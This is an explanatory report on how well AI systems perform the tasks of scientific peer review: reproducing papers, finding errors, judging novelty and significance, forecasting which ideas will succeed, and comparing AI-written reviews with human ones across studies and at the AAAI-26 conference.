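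These results do not show that most claims in the best ICML papers are false. The median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that the agents had skipped, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Cost was a serious obstacle. SAI estimated that, at Google Cloud's public prices, a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for a typical paper, more than $100,000 each for 17 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

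Many of the failures were probably still caused by problems with the papers' code or data. The CORE-Bench results showed that agents with good scaffolds can run almost any working code package, so missing files and broken dependencies are more likely causes than an agent's incompetence. Four papers also relied on models that were no longer available, so nobody could rerun them exactly, but that doesn't mean the original results were wrong.

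When the code runs but produces a different number, it is harder to tell whether the paper or the audit is wrong. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), which the Russian technology site iXBT describes, had AI agents analyse the data from an astronomy paper in twelve reasonable ways, varying which objects to include, which parts of the sky to mask and how to correct the measured distances. The estimates of one length ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one of the twelve matched the published value of about 2.70. The astronomy paper stated the correction that mattered, but the agents did not recognise its importance until they saw its effect. An auditor who ran just one of the other eleven analyses might have concluded that the paper contained an error.

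The same experiment shows that a successful rerun can also mislead. An agent that tries enough variants may reach the published number by luck, or by adjusting its choices until they give the expected answer. The astronomy researchers guarded against this by fixing all twelve analyses in advance and comparing the results with the published value only at the end.

Independent attempts at the same paper can expose some of the agents' own mistakes. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an August 2026 post by Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face, describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers, or about 510. But teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and if all of these were among the 510, another team disagreed with nearly half of the apparent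 failures. In its instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face also asked them to attempt papers that came without code. An agent that has to write the code itself has many more chances to depart from the original method.

A person can check the most convincing errors in the SAI audit without repeating the experiments, so these findings don't depend on an agent's skill at running them. According to 虎嗅网, one paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper reported reliability scores from a judge model that appears nowhere in its code, and no script could produce the table.

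### When models find clear errors in most articles

Models can also report so many errors that their reports are useless. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals. He asked whether each article contained clear errors in the design or application of its research methods, and told the models not to mention errors they were unsure about. The models answered yes for 58% to almost 100% of the articles with usable answers, depending on the journal and model.

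The answers depended more on the model than on the journal. In the journal *Humanities*, GPT-OSS 120B flagged clear errors in 58% of the articles, while Gemma 3 27B flagged them in 97% of nearly the same articles. Gemma's rate was at least 97% in every journal. If, for example, half the articles were flawed and Gemma flagged all of those, a flag would raise the probability that an article is flawed from 50% to at most about 51.5%.

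Thelwall informally checked the claims about 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to be sure about. He did not calculate precision. All three models are older and weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker also flagged nearly every paper, so a high share of flagged papers does not by itself mean that a checker is bad. Most long papers contain some small mistake, which makes "Does this paper contain an error?" a poor question. A useful checker has to identify particular mistakes that someone can confirm. Finding such mistakes was easier for Bianchi and colleagues because they excluded experimental design, which Thelwall's question was about.

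A recent dispute in economics shows how hard it can be to settle complaints about method. An anonymous audit used AI tools to examine 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality have influenced debates over wealth taxes. Pielke reports in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that the audit listed 147 serious problems, none severe enough to overturn a paper's core result. It classed 53 as major defects and the other 94 as "contested choices". Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California. Many of the 94 contested choices may never have an agreed answer, because competent economists could defend either side.

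Thelwall's main question was simpler and had known answers. He gave the same models only the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models recognised only 12% to 18% of the retractions, although every retraction predated their training cut-offs by at least nine months. They wrongly called an article retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers on the full texts. A model working from memory will usually miss a retraction, so a reviewer checking citations should look up whether each source has been retracted.

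### Order among the errors that people missed

Natural errors in published papers are the ones people missed when checking, whereas experimenters choose how hard planted errors are to find. The difficulty of natural errors is therefore more relevant to deciding whether an AI system would add anything to human review, though it may differ from skill to skill. Authors probably catch a larger share of their wrong totals than of their invalid proof steps, and if so, the numerical errors left in print would be unusually hard to find.

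Results on natural errors do not support the idea that AI systems learn to check numbers before mathematics. In SPOT, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs over four runs. Excluding figure duplication, it found only about 40% of the other errors, most of which were mismatched values. The comparison rests on one model and a few dozen errors, and some of the mismatches also involved figures, where o3 was weak.

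By the human standard, AI systems have already acquired part of the skill of checking mathematics and numbers. Reviewers at leading venues had missed all 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, although reviewers seldom try to list every minor error, such as a wrong subscript. Their AI checker found 60% of planted errors, and 17% of its flags were wrong, so it fell short of the fixed standard on both measures.

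Audits of real errors cannot yet show where the other skills fall in the order. Both answer keys exclude errors that a reader could confirm only from code or cited papers, and a lack of novelty or significance rarely leads to a correction or withdrawal. Flaws in method sometimes do, but SPOT contains only two faults in experimental setup. This shortage could also affect which skills improve first. Zhang and Abernethy set aside 980 withdrawn papers for training and validating future checkers, and three-quarters of them are in mathematics or physics. A model trained on those papers would mostly learn to find mistakes in derivations.

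## Tests of judging novelty and significance

A reviewer judges novelty by asking whether anyone has done the work before, and significance by asking whether it will matter and to whom. The deletion rule in the invented paper on text classifiers is not new, but it could still be significant if it led people who classify text to clean their data. A company with millions of badly labelled messages would value the rule more than a theorist would, and both would be right.

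Judging novelty is partly a search problem. The reviewer has to find the earlier speech-recognition paper before she can compare the two rules directly. She then has to judge whether the new use adds enough. Judging significance combines a forecast with a value judgment. Researchers can check the forecast later, for example by counting citations, but they can compare a value judgment only with other people's.

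### From claims to a verdict with sources

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that checks novelty in four steps, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the reading.

1. **Extracting the claims.** The model states the paper's main problem in 5 to 15 words and lists up to three contributions, such as a method or a dataset. It describes the problem in general terms, because earlier work would not contain names that the team coined. It then writes a search query and two paraphrases for each item.
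2. **Finding earlier work.** An academic search engine runs the 6 to 12 queries. The system keeps only the results that the engine rates as full matches, and removes duplicates, the paper itself and anything published later. It takes up to 50 papers on the main problem and up to 10 for each contribution.
3. **Comparing full texts.** The model reads the paper beside each candidate for a contribution, one at a time, and decides whether the candidate refutes the claim to novelty. To answer yes, it must quote matching passages from both papers. Ordinary code then looks for the quotations in the texts, and if they aren't there, the verdict changes to "cannot refute". The model also sorts the papers on the main problem into a tree of related approaches.
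4. **Writing the report.** A fixed template sets out the verdicts with their sources and quotations.

For a paper on training AI agents, the system reduced 2,328 search results to 73 papers. The paraphrased queries would matter most for the invented paper, because the speech group used another name for the rule. A search for the team's own term would miss the group's work, but a search for "removing mislabelled examples before training" might find it. If every query missed it, no later step could recover it.

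The system is more likely to miss earlier work than to wrongly dispute a claim of novelty. Zhang and colleagues chose this balance because a false challenge harms authors more than a missed overlap does. "Cannot refute" therefore means only that the system found no convincing match. The software that reads PDFs garbles equations, so the system could mistake a known theorem in different notation for a new one. It also compares a contribution with only one earlier paper at a time, so it could accept a contribution as new when its two halves come from different papers.

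Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related work that authors overlooked, but they leave comparison with human reviewers to later experiments. The system therefore has no published detection rate or precision. They also say it does not measure significance.

### Agreement with reviewers

Agreement figures do exist for an earlier system, described in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 wrote keyword queries for a submission, combined the results with the papers that the submission cites, and kept the 20 closest. It then read these papers' titles, abstracts and introductions, compared them with the submission's claims, and wrote a review-style paragraph on novelty.

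The test used 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty. The table shows how often each reviewer's reasoning and conclusion matched those of a human reviewer. OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer are models trained on conference reviews.

| Reviewer | Same reasoning (%) | Same conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.5 | 75.3 |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6 | 51.5 |
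| OpenReviewer | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| System with a simple prompt | 39.3 | 24.7 |

The system agreed with reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with one another, but the comparison was biased in its favour. GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, condensed the human reviews into the reference versions, and judged whether the two matched. Afzal and colleagues had designed the prompts after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. Three PhD students also compared pairs of assessments without relying on GPT-4.1's verdicts. They preferred the system's assessment to the human one in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie. This suggests the two are of similar quality, though the students made only 100 judgments across all the systems.

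Most of the system's advantage came from instructions to check a paper's account of earlier work independently and to compare each contribution separately. These instructions raised agreement on conclusions from 24.7% to 71.5%, before the more elaborate steps were added. As with planted errors, a test that used only a simple prompt would have made AI systems seem much further from acquiring this skill.

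The search was weaker than one would expect from the agreement figures. In a test on 100 submissions, keyword search alone recovered only 32% of the full system's ten closest papers. Most of the others came from the submissions' bibliographies. Authors don't cite earlier papers that they want to hide or don't know about, and a novelty check is most useful in those cases.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

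In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent some submissions to two independent committees. Afzal and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. In a similar experiment in 2014, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the submissions at random, they would disagree on 37.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance. But if each accepted a quarter and they disagreed on 23%, each would still reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted.

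Those decisions covered every quality of a paper. On novelty alone, the human reviewers in the table reached the same conclusion 62.8% of the time, which limits the score that even a perfect judge could get. Suppose each paper is either new enough or not, and each reviewer independently gives the correct verdict with probability *r*. Two reviewers then agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)².

For this to equal 62.8%, *r* must be about 75.3%. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a single reviewer only about 75.3% of the time, which is also the system's score.

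A judge who never read the papers could get the same score. Suppose each reviewer answered "not new enough" 75.3% of the time, regardless of the paper. Two reviewers would again agree 62.8% of the time, and a program that always answered "not new enough" would agree with a reviewer 75.3% of the time. The real system did vary its verdicts, with 16.3% more favourable than the reviewer's and 3.0% less favourable. But we can't tell from its agreement score alone how close it is to a perfect judge.

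Low agreement with reviewers is also ambiguous, because it may come from noisy labels or a weak model. Using several reviewers per paper helps to tell which. If each reviewer is right 75.3% of the time, the majority verdict of three is right about 85% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with that verdict about 85% of the time, while a judge only as reliable as one reviewer would agree with it about 68% of the time.

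### Novelty on a five-point scale

To reduce noise in the reviewers' ratings, Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, started with 6,410 submissions to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 and removed any whose novelty ratings differed by more than one point. After further checks, 1,381 research ideas remained, each graded from 1 (everything in it already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). A model receives a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, so it doesn't have to search for them.

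Leading models did badly on this test. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave it to six of them in *Think-Probe-Respond* and averaged each model's F1 score over the five grades. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 17.1 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.1. Picking grades at random would score about 18.5, given how many test ideas have each grade. The models were off by 0.8 to 1.0 grades on average, but answering "3" every time would give an error of 0.86.

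The models mostly gave grades of 3 or 4 and almost never recognised the best or worst ideas. Yet their written reasons often matched the reviewers'. An automatic comparison found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave 80% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 69% of those about what was new. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about novelty better than their grades suggest.

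To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. It scored 20.0 to 25.2 across nine smaller open models. That is better than the leading models' own grades, but guessing each grade in proportion to how common it is would score about 20. The classifier had also learned from 1,104 graded examples that the leading models had not seen, so part of the improvement may come from learning where ICLR reviewers draw the line between a 3 and a 4.

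Another weakness of the answer key is that it combines novelty with significance. ICLR had asked reviewers to rate "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", and Schopf and Färber averaged the two ratings. Reviewers could have given a low rating to an idea that was new but trivial, and a model that correctly called it new would then lose marks. The low scores are good evidence that the models can't reproduce these ratings without examples, but weaker evidence that they can't recognise a new idea.

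A narrower test, of whether models can tell that a research question is unstudied, gave almost the opposite result. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Its ordinary answers exaggerated what related papers had established and made the questions sound partly studied. All six leading systems showed this kind of gap, which ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points.

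When Zyskind supplied papers that had already answered a question, the models recognised this in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers, so they were not simply calling everything new. Building a fixed answer from Astra's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised its rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%.

Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps. Measuring progress by reading ordinary answers could therefore miss most of the improvement. Forty questions are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but a difference between 8% and 98% is far too large to be due to chance.

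### What model reviewers pay attention to

A model may also fail to mention novelty because it concentrates on something else. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews by eight models with expert reviews of 676 papers that ICLR had rejected. Another model labelled each strength and weakness by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by whether it concerned validity, novelty, clarity or impact.

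The models concentrated on technical validity, while the experts spread their comments more evenly. All eight models, including the reasoning models, often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it. Shin and colleagues did not check whether any comment was correct, so their result shows what the models and experts paid attention to rather than how well they judged it. Reviewers had rejected all of the papers, some presumably for lack of novelty, which also widened the gap between the models and the experts.

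Praising novelty is easier than criticising it. A model can repeat a paper's claim that its method is the first of its kind, but to dispute the claim it needs to know of an earlier paper. *NovBench* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests of GPT-4o and a model specialised in reviewing, positive comments on novelty drew almost entirely on contributions stated in the papers. This conflicts with the suggestion, in the training-text argument, that models would soon learn to call papers incremental. The general models seem to have learned to praise fluently first, although *NovBench* also found that models trained on reviews could be too harsh.

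Teo and colleagues found that human reviewers still criticise novelty more than some newer models do. They suggest that busy reviewers avoid checking technical details exhaustively. A general remark about originality takes less time than following a proof. Models therefore shouldn't necessarily copy the human balance between comments on novelty and comments on technical detail.

Recent models may also neglect novelty less than earlier ones did. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three recent models with human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. Concerns about methodological novelty were frequent in both sets. Missing baselines came up more often in the models' reviews, and computing costs more often in the human ones.

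### Predicting which idea will work

Significance depends partly on whether an idea works, and researchers can test predictions about that against experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing methods from conference papers. A model read descriptions of both methods, without results, and predicted which would win on more benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers.

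To guard against leaked answers, each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. People checked the test pairs against the original papers. The model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the correct method both times.

The trained system was right on 77% of the pairs, while GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues call the untrained score no better than guessing, but the baseline is less clear because an answer counts only if it is right in both orders. Tossing a coin for each presentation would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%. A score of 52% could therefore reflect some skill that the model applied inconsistently.

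Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, which could easily be luck. Picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised the human score to 60%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment and might have done better with the days researchers normally spend before starting a project. It is safer to conclude that the system was about as good as these experts than that it beat them.

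Wen and colleagues tested the system with misleading cues by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and its accuracy held up. They also tested it on 35 projects that had never been public, where it scored 63.6%. Those projects carried almost no risk of leaked results, but the score is 13 points lower than on published pairs and comes from a small sample.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. They made 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on most of them. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test set protects less well against memorization, because its ideas date from the same years as the training ideas. They also report that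 the skill carried over to later papers from other fields.

Mule and colleagues also trained a version by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it scored 71.35% while explaining its choices. A program can supply the reward because the leaderboard records which idea won. This part of significance therefore becomes checkable once somebody has run the experiments, although the checkability argument places significance last on the grounds that no program can score it.

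Models were already good at a related task in 2024. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models and 171 neuroscientists saw two versions of an abstract and had to choose the one with the real result. On average, the models were correct 81.4% of the time and the experts 63.4%. But an altered abstract may contain clues that someone forecasting a result before the experiment wouldn't have, such as a result that doesn't fit the described method well.

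### Predicting citations

An idea that works may still attract little interest. According to *MIRAI* (2026), researchers have predicted citations and similar measures for well over a decade, sometimes with simple models that used hand-picked features of a paper. Tong and colleagues' model, trained to pick the more cited of two papers, is a stronger version of these earlier predictors.

Tong and colleagues tested each pair of papers in both orders and required the same correct choice both times. One small model scored only 5.3% before training, far below chance, presumably because it usually favoured the paper in one position. Training raised its score to 61.9%, but much of that increase could have come from learning to ignore the order rather than from better judgement.

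A model could also use an author's fame as a shortcut, since well-known authors attract citations whatever their papers contain. Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic and published in the same quarter, and separately compared papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved their two main models by 8 to 12 percentage points. The model also improved on papers published after its base model's release, which its original training data could not have covered.

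The larger of the two main models was trained only on citations, but it chose the paper with the higher ICLR review score in 88.5% of pairs and the one with more online attention in 86.3%. These results suggest that it learned what appeals to researchers in general. They don't show that it can recognise important work that researchers overlook, because citations, review scores and online attention all depend on people noticing the work.

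*ReviewGuard* (2026) claims some success at recognizing overlooked work. It compares ratings from a trained model and from human reviewers on the 1,000 most-cited of 5,567 accepted papers. The model rated the most-cited tenth of these papers 0.54 points higher than people did. But it rated all 1,000 an average of 0.31 points higher, so more than half of that difference reflects its higher ratings overall. Because the analysis covers only highly cited papers, it also doesn't show how often the model would overrate a paper that nobody went on to use.

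A stricter method is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Proof of Time* (2026) sets a cut-off date, asks models to predict later citations, prizes and benchmark records, and scores the answers when the results arrive. This prevents the outcomes from leaking to the models, but the test's designers still have to choose which outcomes count as success. For example, a safety tool that was widely used but rarely cited would score badly on citations.

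### Late, or hard to measure

Whether AI systems acquire this skill last depends on which part of it one means. Once models have the relevant earlier papers, they can usually tell that a question is not new, so the more likely obstacle is finding those papers, which researchers could measure directly. Zhang and colleagues plan a test based on reviews that name specific earlier work, including cases where several reviewers independently named the same paper. The test would provide an answer key and a detection rate, so researchers could hold novelty checking to the same fixed standard as citation checking.

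By mid-2025, a specially trained model could predict which idea would work about as well as experts, so by the human standard, AI systems did not acquire forecasting late. In tests from that spring, by comparison, o3 found only about a fifth of the natural errors in SPOT. However, matching experts at forecasting is a low bar because people are poor at it. The early success also depended on special training, and general models may reach the same level later, as GPT-5.4 nearly did on the citation pairs.

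Models still score low on other tests of taste. On *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which covers 300 papers from six disciplines, Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored roughly 20 to 33 without tools and 47 to 52 with structured tools. Proposing good research also seems harder for models than choosing between two proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that a research community went on to pursue. In blind reviews, experts placed the AI proposals furthest behind real papers on expected chance of success.

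There may be no point at which AI systems acquire the value judgment. If a theorist and an engineer disagree about the deletion rule because they want different things, a better model would not resolve the disagreement. It could predict what each would say, but someone would still have to decide whose view should guide the conference.

AI systems are most likely to lag in recognizing papers that change a field, because there are few such papers to learn from and their citations may come years late. Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their system might miss such a paper because it applies the same criteria to everything. To test this, researchers would need to take a model whose training text ended before the breakthrough and show it the paper among others from the same year that looked equally promising but led nowhere.

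## AI and human reviews compared, in studies and at conferences

The simplest way to evaluate an AI review is to ask someone who knows the field how good it is, and by that measure AI systems caught up with people early. In a 2023 pilot study by Robertson, described by Wu and colleagues, ten participants gave reviews by GPT-4 and by people the same average score for helpfulness. In the same year, GPT-4 missed nearly half of the errors that Liu and Shah planted. Ten participants are too few to prove much, but readers can find a review helpful without knowing whether it is right.

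Suppose two reviewers read the invented paper on text classifiers. One makes six criticisms, all correct, and the other makes twenty, of which fourteen are correct. An editor who reads only the reviews will probably prefer the longer one because it looks more thorough. That may be the better choice, since it contains more than twice as many correct criticisms. But the team would have to find the six wrong ones, and the editor's preference wouldn't show that the review contained any errors.

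### Scientists who rated one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided much of this problem by splitting reviews into single criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. Of these papers, 73 were published in *Nature Communications* and the rest in *Nature* and its other sister journals.

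For each paper, the researchers took up to three of the journal's first-round reviews and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscript. The models could open supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web, excluding the publisher's sites. Each model could make at most five criticisms.

A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 (better left out) to 2 (addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper). For criticisms that scored at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Finally, the scientist chose the best and worst human reviewers of the paper. The table's last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, well supported and of the highest significance.

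| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| Worst human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant. The gap in correctness is partly due to the scientists choosing the best human after rating every criticism. The midpoint between the best and worst humans is about 86%, so the AI reviewers were about as accurate as an ordinary human reviewer, or slightly less.

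The design may have helped the AI reviewers in two ways. Their instructions required them to support each criticism with quotations, which the human reviewers were not asked to do. A limit of five criticisms may also have led them to keep only their strongest points, while the average human review made nearly nine. The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, because the form asked them to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones, and this could have biased the ratings in either direction.

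The ratings are noisy too. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they rated most criticisms correct. They agreed on significance 59.9% of the time. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between reviewers, so it is unlikely to have produced the pattern in the table.

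The scientists rated only how much each criticism mattered to the paper it was about, so the high significance scores do not show that AI systems can judge how significant a paper is.

### What the scientists praised and complained about

The scientists also wrote comments, from which Kim and colleagues identified 132 strengths and 260 weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common strength, with 45 comments, was rigour about statistics and method, such as noticing that measurements were not independent. Another 28 comments praised the AI reviewers for reading the code. In a physics paper, GPT-5.2 noticed that the equation for a wavefunction did not make clear which of two versions the authors had used, and that the code allowed both. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. Fifteen comments praised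 the AI reviewers for catching contradictions between sections.

The most common weakness, noted in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle-physics paper for omitting details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, keeps them internally, and physicists don't expect authors to publish them. Another 46 comments said that the AI reviewers were too harsh or asked for work beyond the paper's scope.

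In 37 cases the AI review listed something as missing that was in the paper. For example, a review by Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation and several lines of text on that correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the amount of material. When an AI reviewer runs out of room for everything it has read, it summarises, and details are lost. This fits the locality argument, because the evidence was available but far from the passage that prompted the criticism.

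As with clinical trials, AI reviewers seem better at noticing a departure from a standard than at judging whether it matters. However, the counts don't measure how often AI reviewers detect bugs, because nobody counted the bugs they missed. Scientists may also comment on code because they are surprised that a reviewer read it.

The AI reviewers also tended to agree with one another. When two AI reviewers' criticisms were paired in every possible way, about 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Short lists exaggerate this contrast because they produce fewer possible pairs. Two shared criticisms account for 2 of 25 pairs when each reviewer makes five criticisms, but 2 of 81 when each makes nine. List length could therefore produce a threefold difference, and the measured difference was about sixfold. Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46.3% of the human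 reviewers' criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct.

### An automatic version of the scientists' ratings

Because 469 hours is a lot of expert time to use on each new model, Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge applies the same criteria to reviews of 78 of the papers. An AI reviewer's precision is the share of its criticisms that are correct, well supported and highly significant. Its detection rate is the share of the human criticisms with those three qualities that it also makes.

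| Model | Precision (%) | Detection rate (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 |

In each of these pairs, the newer model has the lower F1 score. A decline in reviewing skill across three companies would be surprising, and part of the explanation is the number of criticisms each model makes. GPT-5.4 made an average of 3.6 when its limit was five. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to fifteen, it made 7.4, its detection rate rose to 42.3%, and its precision rose slightly to 95.5%. The model had evidently left out good criticisms under the lower limit. This also suggests that the limit of five did little to inflate the quality of the AI reviews in the original study.

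But the precision figures look too high. According to the benchmark, 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms meet all three criteria. When scientists rated the same model's reviews, only 60.0% of the criticisms met all three, and only 86.2% were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75.5% on the benchmark and 53.1% with the scientists, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's two scores differ by only about three points. A lenient judge seems the most likely explanation, though the benchmark may have used new and better reviews. In separate tests, AI judges agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with one another, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that their totals will match.

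### Paid reviewers and former editors

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared whole reviews and got a far more lopsided result. They work with rapidPeer, which pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 of its human reviews, covering 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs and favoured the AI review in 87% of their judgments. King said he had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers.

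If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgments, and a majority of the editors must have preferred the AI review in at least eight pairs. This is strong evidence that these editors usually preferred the AI reviews, but it comes from only ten papers. Even if a majority had preferred the AI review in all ten pairs, editors could still prefer the human review for up to about a quarter of all such papers.

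GPT-5.5 judged many more pairs, but adding judgments does not correct a bias that affects all of them. If it tends to choose long, orderly reviews, it could choose the AI review all 134 times for that reason. GPT-5.5 and Claude come from different companies, which reduces the risk that GPT-5.5 favoured its own style, but not the risk that language models favour similar styles.

The AI reviews also scored higher on average in all seven areas that King and Worthington assessed: sources, weaknesses, methods, theory and ideas, framing, communication, and figures and tables. This is weak evidence about which skill AI systems acquired first, because a judge whose overall impression influenced every score would produce the same result. None of the seven areas directly measures whether the criticisms are true, although King also credits AI reviews with greater accuracy. To verify that, the editors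 would have needed to check each criticism against the paper, as Kim and colleagues' scientists did.

Those scientists were less impressed with the AI reviewers when they compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5's in 32.1%. The AI reviewers could make only five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit. If King and Worthington's AI reviews were free to run longer, thoroughness could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but King and Worthington also used newer models and different human reviewers. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls their paper provocative but thinks it doesn't substantiate its headline claims.

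Medical editors have begun comparing human and AI reviews on a more established scale. Schroter, who led the 2008 experiment with altered trials, is working with three colleagues on reviews of submissions to BMJ journals. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary results for five submissions, each with two human reviews and five by AI models from 2024 and 2025. An experienced editor scored every review on the Review Quality Instrument, which has eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5.

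The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), on comments about writing, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80), and on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). The gap was largest for comments about writing, tables and figures, which need the least medical knowledge. All three differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat the 35 reviews as independent, although they cover only five manuscripts and one editor scored them all. The full study will cover 200 submissions to four journals and include a second editor and a survey of authors.

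### A review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews on live submissions in late 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built around GPT-5. It examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft review. It could also run Python and search for related work. The reviews took less than a day, cost under a dollar each, and gave no score or recommendation.

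Authors and programme committee members could then rate their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to 2. The table shows how much better or worse the AI reviews did than the human ones, on average, across 5,834 responses.

| Aspect of the review | AI advantage |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
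| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents therefore thought that the AI reviews found more errors and also made more. We would expect this from a reviewer that comments on more things, but it could also reflect a real gain in skill. The survey can't show which explanation is right because nobody checked the errors.

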